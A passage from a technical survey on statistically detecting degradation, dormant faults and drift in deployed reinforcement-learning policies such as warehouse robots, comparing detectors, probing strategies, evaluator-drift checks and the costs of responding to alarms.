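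Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE included this check. Both studies compared the steps after a fault with earlier steps, so some of their reported accuracy may come from detecting elapsed time rather than the fault. In Pusher, a task in which an arm pushes an object, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for nine of ten faults, whether minor or severe. A score that mainly tracked the time step would produce similar AUROCs across faults.

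The table gives results for five of the detectors, averaged over the nine faults. The time-series detector computes statistics over a moving window, much as DEXTER does. The density detector measures how rare similar data were in the normal flights. Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance used in Hotelling's test. A flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps. The last column gives the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of faulty steps.

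| Detector | AUROC | Mean delay (steps) | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 37.8% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38.4% |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 | 60.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74.3% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 | 80.6% |

PEDM had the best ranking of these five but the longest delay, because its threshold was the highest score among held-out normal transitions. Other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores. A lower threshold would shorten PEDM's delay, but one low enough to flag nearly all faulty steps would also flag more than a third of normal ones (last column). Accumulating scores over many steps could help if the operator calibrates the sum on whole episodes. The poor CUSUM result is for one choice of input and does not contradict the theory, which assumes known likelihoods.

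In the fault most like mechanical wear, the simulator exaggerated every change of state by an amount that grew over 200 steps. PEDM had the highest AUROC, 0.869, but its average delay was 326 of the possible 334 steps. The time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.799 and a delay of 81 steps. Another fault exaggerated the changes only when the main engine fired. PEDM again had the highest AUROC, 0.636, but it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights.

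A short detection delay can also be misleading. When the recorded observations lagged behind the true ones, the time-series detector raised its first alarm after 73 steps on average. However, its AUROC was 0.533 and its scores barely differed from those of normal flights, so most of these alarms probably had little to do with the fault. The exact ranking of the detectors may not hold for other systems, since the tests covered one policy, one task and 20 flights per fault. The difference between how well detectors rank faulty steps and how promptly they raise alarms is better supported, because it also appears in Nasvytis and colleagues' results for Reacher.

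### A detected change without a loss

Five of the nine LunarLander faults altered only the recording. In one of them, Mittag and colleagues let the policy complete a normal flight and then added random noise to the stored observations. The time-series detector identified this change with an AUROC of 0.999 and an average delay of 0.1 steps. The noise could not have lowered the return, because the flight was already over.

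In Danesh and Fern's version of LunarLander, by contrast, the policy received random noise during the flight, and the mean return fell from 213.5 to 185.8. A monitor that receives only the recorded observations could raise the same alarm in both situations. The operator would need the returns, or some other measure of how the flights ended, to distinguish a faulty logger from a lander that is flying badly.

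## Changes that do not show in the deployed policy's own rewards

Some of the LunarLander faults altered the record without affecting the flight. The environment can also change in an important way without altering the record, if the policy never does anything that would reveal the change. Suppose the warehouse robot always takes route A, and someone clears the obstacles from route B. A better policy now exists, but the robot's return is the same as before. Or suppose the gripper motor weakens on a robot that currently only has to walk. The fault doesn't reduce the robot's return until someone asks it to carry a box.

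Neither change counts as degradation yet, because the fixed policy earns as much as it did in the reference period. The robot misses an opportunity for as long as it ignores the clear route. The weak motor will cause a sudden loss when the task changes. Nguyen and Huynh (2026) call such a fault dormant in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*.

### Why passive tests have no power

A passive test uses only the data that the deployed policy produces in normal operation. Any such test amounts to a set C of records that trigger an alarm. Its false-alarm probability is the chance that a record made before the change falls in C, and its power is the same chance for a record made after the change. If records have the same distribution in both periods, then

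P_after(C) = P_before(C) ≤ α.

This holds for every set C, so neither a better statistic nor more data will help. A sequential test has the same problem, because its alarm time has the same distribution as if nothing had changed. In the delay formula log(γ)/D, the divergence D is zero, so the delay is infinite.

According to Nguyen and Huynh, the records are identical if the transition probabilities change only for states and actions that the policy never reaches, because every factor in the probability of a trajectory then stays the same. For example, a motor whose command is always zero does nothing whether it is healthy or worn. The same argument applies to route B, where the rewards change only for an action that the robot never takes.

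Many changes come close to meeting this condition but don't fully meet it. If a test needs 14 uses of a motor to detect a fault, and the robot uses the motor once in 200 crossings, detection takes about 2,800 crossings. A change may also affect the states but not the rewards, in which case a test on transitions can detect it.

### The price of trying the other route

Suppose route A has a mean return of 10, while route B's mean rises from 8 to 14, with a standard deviation of 4 between episodes. The robot can detect this rise only by sometimes taking route B. Until B improves, each episode on B returns 2 less on average than one on A, so taking B in 5% of episodes lowers the mean return by 0.1 per episode.

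The average of four trials of B has a standard deviation of 4/√4 = 2. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the old mean of 8 when that average exceeds 8 + 1.645 × 2 = 11.3. If the true mean is 14, the probability of rejection is 91%. If 5% of episodes try B, four trials take about 80 episodes.

This calculation assumes a single test and a known old mean and variance. For repeated testing with an average run length of 1,000 trials, log(γ)/D gives a delay of about six trials, or 123 episodes. Rejecting a mean of 8 also does not show that B is better than A. A test against a mean of 10 needs nine trials, or 180 episodes, for the same power.

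The trial rate should depend on how often changes occur. Suppose B improves after N episodes and four trials are enough to detect it. A trial rate of ε then costs 2εN before the change and about 16/ε in missed reward after it. The total is smallest when

ε = √(8/N),

which is 9% for a change after 1,000 episodes and 2.8% for one after 10,000. At the best rate, the total loss is about 11√N, so it grows more slowly than the length of the deployment. An operator rarely knows N, but the formula shows that constant heavy testing is wasteful when changes are rare.

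The operator should leave the trial episodes out of the monitor for the policy's ordinary return, because a fall in the return on route B could otherwise look like degradation of a policy that never takes that route.

### Testing whether the best achievable return has changed

If the log already contains a variety of actions, an operator can look for missed opportunities without new trials. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) test whether the optimal Q-function has stayed constant in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. This function, Q(s, a), is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The sum multiplies each reward by a discount factor ρ, which is below 1, once for every step into the future. If the choice of route is the only decision, the change raises Q for route B from 8 to 14, while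 Q for route A and the robot's own return both stay at 10.

The data consist of N independent trajectories over the same T time points, such as the logs of N robots. The basic version of the test works as follows:

1. For each candidate time u, leaving out the first and last tenth of the record, estimate one Q-function from the data before u and another from the data after u.
2. Average the absolute difference between the two over all recorded states and actions, and multiply by √(u(T − u))/T, which gives less weight to times near the ends.
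3. Use the largest result over all u as the test statistic.

The estimates come from fitted Q-iteration, which starts from a guess for Q and fits a regression that predicts r + ρ max Q(s′, a′) from the current state and action. Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The method then replaces the guess with the fitted function and repeats the regression until the estimates settle. Two other versions of the test use the largest difference over all states and actions, with or without dividing it by its standard error.

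To obtain a p-value, Li and colleagues use the prediction error

δ = r + ρ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

If nothing has changed and Q is correct, the error δ has a mean of zero given everything that came before. Errors at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, even if the rewards are strongly correlated. The researchers multiply each estimated error by an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, recompute the statistic, and repeat this 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of these simulated statistics that exceed the observed one.

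Unlike a block bootstrap on rewards, this method doesn't require choosing a block length. But it assumes that the recorded state contains all the past information that helps predict the next state and reward. If the log doesn't record that the floor is wet, the errors on a wet afternoon will be correlated, and the p-values may be too small. Li and colleagues suggest adding earlier measurements to the state until the assumption holds.

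The method finds the most recent change by applying the test to the last few time points and extending the interval backwards until the test first rejects. The longest interval tested before that rejection is the latest stable period, whose data an engineer can use to train a new policy.

### What the log must contain

The test cannot estimate the value of actions missing from the log, so a frozen policy that always takes the same action in a given state does not provide suitable data. A policy can satisfy the coverage condition by taking the best action most of the time and a random one in a small fraction of steps. This fraction must be above zero and, for the result that Li and colleagues cite, at most 1 − ρ², or 19% for ρ = 0.9.

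The theory also requires a single best action in every state, with a clear margin over the next best. This condition fails when two routes are equally good, as they would be when a gradually improving route B matches route A. The influence of the starting state must also fade over time, and all trajectories must share the same dynamics at each time point. A fleet of robots whose joints wear out at different dates would not meet this last condition.

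A rejection does not prove that a better policy exists. If an energy charge lowers the reward of every action by the same amount, Q changes but the best action does not. After a rejection, anyone monitoring the deployed policy therefore needs to compare it with a newly trained one.

### Simulations and a study of medical interns

Li and colleagues simulated a system with one state variable and two actions chosen by coin flip. They generated 25 or 100 trajectories of 100 time points each, with either the rewards or the transitions changing at time 50. The test kept false positives near 5% in each setting, and its power rose with the number of trajectories and the amount of data from before the change. It detected abrupt changes more often than gradual ones. They repeated each setting only 100 times, which is too few to reveal a small error in the false-positive rate.

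In a second simulation, with 100 people and a change at time 25 of 50, the test rejected too often when the interval began exactly at the change. The first few states after the change still reflected the old dynamics, so the interval did not look stable. When the interval began five time points later, the error rate returned to its intended level. The estimated change times therefore clustered at 30 instead of 25.

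The researchers then analysed data from the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in their first year of training in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, an app sent activity suggestions to randomly chosen participants, on average a quarter of them. The reward was the average step count. The test detected changes among interns in emergency medicine and paediatrics but not among those in family practice.

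For each specialty, Li and colleagues trained one policy on all of the first 22 weeks and another on only the data after the detected change. They used the last four weeks to estimate how well each would perform. In emergency medicine, the policy trained on recent data gained an estimated 130 to 170 steps a day over the policy trained on all 22 weeks. In paediatrics, it lost about 40 to 110. The paediatrics p-values suggested that the dynamics changed at least twice and that the latest resembled the earliest. Discarding the old data therefore also discarded useful information. Nobody knows when the dynamics changed, or whether they did, so the study shows how the test behaves on real data but not how accurate it is.

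Li and colleagues left tests of the transition and reward functions to future research. Wang, Shi and Wu followed in 2023 with *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making*. Nguyen and Huynh describe this method as detecting shifts in logged data while controlling the false-alarm probability. The method still needs varied actions in the log because, like any passive test, it cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of the logged data the same.

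### Comparing the deployed policy with an alternative

An operator who already has an alternative policy in mind can estimate its return from the log without testing the whole Q-function. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this for contextual bandits, where each decision has a context, an action and a reward, and the action doesn't affect later contexts or rewards. Choosing a route at the start of each crossing is an example, provided the choice doesn't affect later crossings.

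Let h(a | x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in context x, and π(a | x) the same probability for the alternative. The importance weight is

w = π(a | x) / h(a | x).

Under the logging policy, the average of w × reward has the same expected value as the reward under the alternative policy. For example, if the robot takes route B in 5% of episodes and the alternative always takes it, each B episode has a weight of 20 and each A episode a weight of zero. After B's reward improves to 14, the expected weighted reward is 0.05 × 20 × 14 = 14.

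The estimate is unbiased but noisy. In this example, one weighted return has a standard deviation of 64, so the average over 80 episodes has a standard error of 7.1. A plain average of the four trials of B would have a standard error of about 2. Doubly robust estimators reduce the noise by starting from a prediction of the return and applying the weight only to the prediction error. Using B's old mean of 8 as the prediction lowers the standard error to 3.5, and using an accurate prediction of 14 lowers it to 2.0. A poor prediction increases the noise but doesn't introduce bias, as long as the action probabilities are correct.

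Waudby-Smith and colleagues place a confidence sequence around such estimates, so the operator can check them after every decision. Their main results require rewards between 0 and 1, so returns must have known limits and be rescaled. In gated deployment, the operator switches policies as soon as the confidence sequence shows that the alternative is better. This limits the probability of ever switching to a worse policy, as long as the relative value of the two policies stays the same.

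When the environment drifts, the method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues estimates the alternative policy's average value so far. This average responds slowly to a change after a long stable period, as does Podkopaev and Ramdas's running risk. Restarting the comparison at regular intervals, as e-detectors do with their evidence, would avoid most of this delay.

The method needs the probability of every logged action, which engineers should record at the time of the decision. It also needs h to be positive wherever π is positive. A deterministic policy fails this requirement for every action it does not take. Algorithms based on upper confidence bounds fail it too, because they choose a single action given the past. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, so every action has some chance, but the exact probabilities can be hard to compute.

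Very small probabilities produce very large weights. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial in which most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. The typical weight for a treated patient is 5, while the largest is 1,000. The researchers' intervals depend on the observed variance instead of the largest possible weight, so a few rare cases need not make the comparison useless.

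The restriction to bandits is important for robots because the weights for individual actions multiply over an episode of many steps. If the logging policy takes the alternative's preferred action with a probability of 0.95 at each of 1,000 steps, a trajectory that follows the alternative throughout has a weight of about 10²². It is more practical to choose one policy at random at the start of each episode and record the probability of that choice. Even then, the method's assumptions fail if using one route wears out the joints and lowers the return of later crossings.

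### Policies chosen for fast detection

Random trials can reveal a change, but other actions may reveal it sooner, because the detection delay depends on the policy through the information number I_π, as described in the previous section. Chen and colleagues, studying a warehouse with abruptly changing demand, define the best detection policy as the one with the shortest delay. That policy depends on the change and on the detector, and it need not earn much reward. By contrast, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, keep the original controller running until the alarm.

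In the warehouse, Chen and colleagues found that keeping the stock full at all times works best for detecting any change in demand. Shortages then seldom hide part of the demand, but holding all that stock is expensive. Most systems will have no single best policy, because the fastest way to detect one change, such as a worn joint, will differ from the fastest way to detect another, such as a slippery floor.

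To save money, an operator could use the detection policy only after a passive test has found some evidence of a change. This would work for changes that are faintly visible in normal operation, but not for a dormant fault, which would leave no evidence for the passive test to find.

### Scheduled probing in DARLING

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) avoids this problem by testing on a fixed schedule. It is a wrapper for learning agents in environments that change abruptly at unknown times. At regular intervals, it replaces the agent's actions with uniformly random ones for a whole episode. It uses the resulting data only to detect changes, not to train the agent.

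For problems with a finite number of states, DARLING keeps a separate set of data series for every combination of state, action and time step. One series holds the rewards. There is also a series for each possible next state, which holds a 1 if the system moved there and a 0 otherwise. A change in the mean of any series triggers an alarm, and the agent then starts learning again from scratch.

Complete coverage requires a lot of data. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 800 reward series and 8,000 transition series. Even if random actions reached all states equally often, each combination of state, action and step would appear on average only once in 40 probing episodes, or once in 800 episodes overall if one episode in 20 is used for probing. Some states may be almost unreachable. If reaching a state requires choosing the right one of four actions at ten successive steps, random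 actions succeed about once in a million attempts. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore assume that probing can reach the places where changes may occur.

They measure performance by dynamic regret, the total return lost compared with using the best policy for each episode. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, M changes and K episodes, DARLING's regret grows as

√(S A H³ M K),

apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The growth with √K reflects the same trade-off as the route example, where the loss grew with √N: frequent probing costs reward before a change, and infrequent probing costs reward after it. For linear models with many or infinitely many states, the corresponding result requires the operator to know how easily probing reaches the relevant directions.

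Gerogiannis and colleagues report that DARLING outperformed existing methods on benchmarks with abrupt and gradual changes. They also show why proven regret bounds are not enough in practice. An earlier method, MASTER, looks for changes indirectly by checking whether the agent's regret is too high. They calculate that its test cannot raise an alarm until more than 10¹⁹ episodes have passed, and they also found an error in its proof.

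DARLING's regret bound applies to an agent that relearns after each alarm. For a frozen policy, the probing schedule and the separate data series are still useful, but the bound does not give a false-alarm rate or a detection delay. An operator would need to calibrate these on healthy probing episodes.

### Diagnostic pulses for unused motors

If the possible faults are known in advance, a short, specific test can replace random actions. Nguyen and Huynh use a library of diagnostic movements, each designed to exercise one motor. A model predicts how a healthy motor and one with a reference fault, such as 35% effectiveness, would respond. Suppose a healthy knee would move 10 degrees and the faulty one 3.5, but the knee actually moves 5. It falls 5 degrees short, which is 0.77 of the 6.5-degree shortfall predicted for the reference fault. If the response is proportional to effectiveness, the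 knee motor is at 1 − 0.77 × 0.65 = 50% effectiveness.

The full method compares whole trajectories. Let r be the observed response minus the predicted healthy response, and let h be the predicted faulty response minus the predicted healthy response. The score is the inner product of r and h divided by the length of h, so it is large only when r has a large component in the direction expected from the fault.

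The method sorts the scores into a few categories and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each motor is faulty. It then selects the movement with the greatest expected reduction in risk relative to its cost. It estimates fault severity separately, and only from scores that favour a fault over normal operation. An error in the severity estimate therefore cannot cause, prevent or delay an alarm.

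Nguyen and Huynh compared the method with seven others, including a random choice of movements, on six simulated robots with dormant motor faults. The percentages of faults detected, averaged over five random seeds, were:

| Simulated robot | Random choice | Best of the seven | Matched pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Hopper | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
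| Humanoid | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Swimmer | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Walker2d | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |

The method's detection rate was more than double that of the best competing method in HalfCheetah, but it missed most faults in Humanoid and did not have the highest rate in Walker2d. All of these rates come from trials with a fault, so they alone cannot show whether a method detects more faults because it raises more false alarms. In another comparison, increasing the number of diagnostic movements from two to four raised the method's detection rate from 20% to 48%.

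Detecting a fault did not guarantee good performance in a later task. In Hopper, one competing method detected just as many faults, but its return afterwards was 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.99 for matched pulses, which gave a better estimate of how much to compensate. This advantage disappeared for mild faults, where the response was too close to the noise. The matched-pulse method also assumes that at most one motor has changed, and its lower bounds on the return in future tasks were violated 15% of the time in one set of trials, so a robot that passes the tests may still have a fault.

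### Cost and safety

Trials risk rare accidents as well as lost return. Suppose each trial of route B has a 1% risk of a fall that loses 500 units. The expected loss from a trial before B improves is then 7 units instead of 2, and testing B in 5% of episodes loses an average of 0.35 units per episode instead of 0.1. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot makes about 50 trials and has a 39% chance of at least one fall. The average loss may be acceptable for a cheap robot in an empty warehouse, but hardly for one that works near people.

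Random actions are especially risky for a system that needs continuous control to stay upright. Diagnostic pulses are easier to limit, because engineers can check each movement in advance and run it during maintenance with the robot supported. But that check may assume healthy motors, even though the test is run because a motor may be faulty. Weaker pulses are less risky, but the robot needs more of them to provide the same evidence. Each of Nguyen and Huynh's diagnostic movements also starts from a prescribed position, and returning a physical robot to it takes time.

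A simulation can help engineers choose safe and informative tests, but it cannot replace them, because it does not contain the unknown fault. Another sensor can sometimes replace a test. Chen and colleagues note that a car can often detect changes in weather or friction with external sensors. Similarly, a camera over route B could show that the obstacles have gone, so the robot would not need to go there to check. If no sensor can observe the change and testing is too dangerous, the operator has no statistical grounds for assuming that the unused part still works.

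## Combining detectors, finding the cause and responding to an alarm

A test on returns can miss a change that a test on transitions detects, and vice versa, so an operator may want to run several monitors at once. The combined system's error rates then depend on how many monitors must raise an alarm before anyone acts.

### Any, most or all

Suppose three independent detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If any one of them can trigger the alarm, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% and the power is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. If all three must agree, the false-alarm rate is 0.05³ = 0.0125% and the power is 0.8³ = 51.2%. A majority vote gives a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and power of 89.6%.

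For a fair comparison, each rule needs thresholds that give the same overall false-alarm rate. In the table, that rate is 5% and the statistics are normally distributed. The rule in the last row adds up the three statistics instead of counting votes.

| Rule | Power if all three detectors respond | Power if only one responds |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 95% | 65% |
| Majority | 98% | 23% |
| All | 95% | 13% |
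| Sum of the statistics | 99.6% | 42% |

The sum is best when a loss affects every signal, and the "any" rule is best when it affects only one. An operator who does not know what form a loss will take should therefore usually prefer the "any" rule.

These figures are only guides, because detectors that use the same data are correlated. In the extreme case, three identical detectors have a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power under every voting rule. However the detectors are correlated, three 5% detectors have a combined false-alarm rate of at most 15% under the "any" rule and 5% under the "all" rule. A majority vote, which *LE3D* (2022) uses on small devices, can reach 7.5% if exactly two detectors raise every false alarm.

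*Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) pairs complementary tests under an "any" rule with a Bonferroni correction. The mixed degradation test instead calibrates the smallest p-value directly, which loses less power when the tests overlap. However, the survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) cites experiments in which groups of drift detectors did not reliably outperform single ones.

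The "all" rule suits signals that have different harmless causes but occur together before a failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses it for robots that learn by imitation. The monitor raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also unusually uncertain. A policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, and some uncertainty occurs even in successful attempts. Because an alarm requires both signals, the monitor's false-alarm probability cannot exceed that of either test alone.

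### Two combined monitors

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues, 2026) applies the "all" rule to an automated parking system. A reinforcement learning agent chooses an anomaly detector for each of seven software services. Page–Hinkley, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mahalanobis tests monitor the services' processor and memory use, and the operator receives an alarm only if all three tests trigger.

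The alarm came about ten minutes after a real software update. The agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.69 to 0.52, so the update did reduce performance. But the tests do not measure performance, and the study covers only one update and gives no false-alarm rate.

The published Mahalanobis figures also don't fit the stated rule, which requires the share of outliers to double and to rise by 0.5. In the table, the share rises only from 0.41 to 0.60. An outlier is a point beyond the 99th percentile of the assumed distribution, so about 1% of healthy points should be outliers. A share of 41% before the update suggests the assumed distribution fitted the data poorly.

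*Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, by Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, studies policies that divide radio capacity among services in a simulated network. It adds three equally weighted scores to form a composite drift index. The scores measure changes in network performance, in the distribution of states and actions, and in the policy network's uncertainty. The uncertainty score counts only when one of the other scores is high or a scheduled check is due.

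After an abrupt, lasting change, the index had an accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for a reward-based monitor. Correlations between its three components ranged from 0.38 to 0.52, so each adds some separate information. However, the index's accuracy, precision (0.89) and recall (0.93) imply that it flagged about 11% of the drift-free data. No theorem limits this false-alarm rate. The method also updates its reference data whenever there is no alarm, so gradual wear could become part of the reference.

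### A worse policy or a faulty measurement

An alarm on returns is evidence that the recorded rewards have fallen. Worn joints could cause this, but so could a faulty speed sensor. To check that the frozen policy is intact, engineers can run it on stored observations and compare its action probabilities with the original ones. They need a separate check for the reward measurement.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies the same problem in language-model products whose output is scored by a second model, the judge. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. Li's method keeps 200 anchor items with fixed human scores, and the current judge re-scores one anchor after every five ordinary items. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

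One e-process monitors this gap and another monitors the product's scores. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes first or within a set waiting period after the product alarm. If the waiting period ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system".

Li tested the method on two collections of human-rated text, with 60 simulated streams per condition. A rolling z-test, which compared recent anchor gaps with the baseline at a 5% level after every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in the first collection and 67% in the second. The e-process raised them on 3%. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test had false-alarm rates of 8% and 3%. When a real update made the judge slightly more lenient, the Page–Hinkley test detected it in only 8% and 40% of streams, while the e-process detected it in 97% and 83%.

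A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the judge's scores, as a worse product would. With a waiting period of 300 items, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on the first collection and in all 120 on the second. (The abstract gives 240 of 240 for the second, but the table contains only 120 runs with a changed judge.) The product had also become worse in half of these runs, and Li counts "judge" as correct there too. The operator therefore has to correct the judge and test the product again after this verdict.

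The anchors must also provide evidence quickly. One simulation used a shorter waiting period and only 50 anchors, re-scored every 20 items. When the judge had changed, the method wrongly gave the verdict "system" in 98 and 112 of 120 runs.

The method also works well for a robot whose reward comes from a model that scores videos. Engineers can store videos with human scores and run them through the current model. However, stored videos do not pass through the robot's camera, so this check cannot detect a dirty lens.

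For a physical sensor, the equivalent of an anchor is a repeated measurement of a known quantity. Engineers could mount the warehouse robot's speed sensor on a test cart that moves at a fixed speed. Suppose the sensor reads 10% low, which reduces the recorded return from 50 to 45, a fall of half a standard deviation. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 needs 38 crossings on average to detect that fall. If one cart run measures the sensor's error with a standard deviation of 2%, the average of four runs has a standard error of 1%, so a 10% error would be obvious.

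Li's guarantee is harder to apply to a sensor because it uses a baseline computed exactly from the judge's stored scores. A sensor's baseline is an estimate, and temperature can alter the readings. The robot must not power the cart, because its worn joints could affect the test. A check at one speed also cannot rule out an error at another speed.

Together, the tests narrow down the cause:

| Return | Recorded movements | Reference measurements | Likely explanation |
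|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Changed | Unchanged | Changed dynamics, such as worn joints |
| Lower | Unchanged | Changed | Faulty reward sensor or evaluator |
| Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed reward, such as a higher energy charge |
| Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged | Harmless drift or a faulty state recorder |

"Unchanged" here means only that a test has not detected a change, and several causes can occur together.

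### How many alarms are real

When degradation is rare, most alarms can be false, as in the earlier example with one degraded batch in 100. Suppose drift begins on only 0.1% of days, and a daily test has a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power. Over 10,000 days, drift begins about ten times, and the test detects about nine of them on the first day. It also raises about 100 false alarms on healthy days, so only about 8% of its alarms (9 of 109) are real.

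Even with 100% power, only 9% of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Another option is to confirm each alarm with a second test on new data. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, 89% of confirmed alarms are real, but the power falls to 81%. The errors may not be independent, however. For example, if a wet floor caused the first false alarm, a second test on the same afternoon is likely to repeat it.

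Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers in that field still lack a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate must be. Standard settings can increase false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common drift detectors under continuous monitoring, and several raised frequent alarms when there was no drift. The population stability index did so almost constantly with batches of fewer than about 200 samples.

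### What each response costs

With about 11 false alarms for every real one, a response is worthwhile on average only if its benefit after a real alarm is at least 11 times the loss it causes after a false one. A brief inspection may meet that standard when an expensive repair does not.

A fallback controller does limited harm after a false alarm. If it earns 35 units per crossing instead of 50, using it for ten crossings loses 150 units, and the loss ends when the operator switches back. But after a real alarm, worn joints may impair the fallback too. Manual control takes up an operator's time, and operators who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

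Retraining can do more lasting harm because the new policy may be worse than the healthy one it replaces. The new policy also needs its own reference episodes before monitoring can resume. If a faulty sensor caused the alarm, retraining will optimize the policy for the wrong reward. Weiß and colleagues let an operator decide whether to retrain, and they train on a mixture of 60% new and 40% old data. In their experiment, this raised the F1 score on new data from 0.52 to 0.65 and kept the score on old data at 0.69, although the feedback came from known labels rather than real operators.

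Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a more cautious rule on prediction models. Their system retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels are available and performance has measurably fallen. It tries out the new model before full release and restores the old one if the trial goes badly. Before real changes began, it retrained one eighth to one third as often as a system that retrained after every alarm.

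This caution had mixed results. When retraining was expensive, the system did better on four of 13 data streams than retraining after every alarm, retraining on a schedule or never responding. When retraining was cheap, systems that retrained often did better. They also did better on a stream with corrupted inputs, where Sadeghian and colleagues had expected being able to restore the old model to help most. Caution is more likely to help with robot policies, which usually cost more to retrain than small prediction models.

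Replacing the reference data takes little effort, but it can hide a performance loss. Alarms tend to occur when recent returns are low, so even when an alarm is false, those returns understate normal performance. If ten crossings average 40 by bad luck and become the new reference, a later fall in the true mean from 50 to 40 will look normal. The operator should first confirm that the robot works well and then collect new episodes for the reference. Automatic responses need particular care because the one Han and Qu studied increased the errors it was meant to reduce.

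### Scoring the monitor together with its response

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured the value of responding to alarms during a single attempt at a task. They ran two vision-language-action policies on simulated robot-arm tasks and saved the complete state of the simulation and policy at regular intervals. They then restarted from the saved states and either let the policy continue or ran a scripted recovery movement before the policy resumed.

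For a third response, stopping the attempt and resetting the robot, they calculated the cost from the logs. The break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × S/F,

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, S is the cost saved by stopping a detected failure early, and F is the cost of an unnecessary reset, including the new attempt. Costs are in units of one reset, and a typical successful attempt costs 0.1.

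One policy failed in 13.7% of attempts. A monitor that checks how long the arm has gone without much movement detected 88% of these failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. Stopping at the alarm saved about 0.09 resets, while an unnecessary reset cost 1.24, so

f* = 0.137/0.863 × 0.88 × 0.09/1.24 ≈ 1.0%.

The threshold was meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on the alarms raised the average number of resets per completed task from 0.30 to 0.38. To avoid raising that average, even a detector that identified every failure at the start would need a false-alarm rate no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy.

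The real monitors scored better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms did not clearly cost less than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons. For weaker policies, which failed more often, one monitor reduced costs in three of six tests.

The choice of response also mattered. In 14 of the first policy's 66 failures, there was a point at which the policy had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding if it continued. That number rose to 34 when the scripted recovery was also available. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving for the two main policies.

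These results depend heavily on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in the study was a simulated timeout, so an early stop saved only time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the monitor always stopped the attempt in time to prevent that damage when it detected a failure, the break-even rate in the example would rise to about 11% and the same monitor would be worth using. An alarm about lasting degradation can also save more than an alarm about a single attempt, because a repair benefits all later crossings.

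### Keeping a failure monitor up to date

Environment drift can make the monitor itself less accurate. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a monitor that predicts whether a robot's current attempt will fail. The frozen version never changes. The detect-and-reset version refits its network and threshold on recent episodes when a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy detects drift. After each episode, the continually refitted version uses the outcome to update only the last layer of its network, keeping the weights close to their original values.

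The table gives the AUROC after changes in conditions, comparing failing and successful attempts at the same task:

| Test | Frozen | Detect-and-reset | Continually refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Ten kitchen goals | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| Seven other kinds of change | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| New random seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Different robot policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |
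| Recorded real-robot runs | 0.536 | 0.543 | 0.656 |

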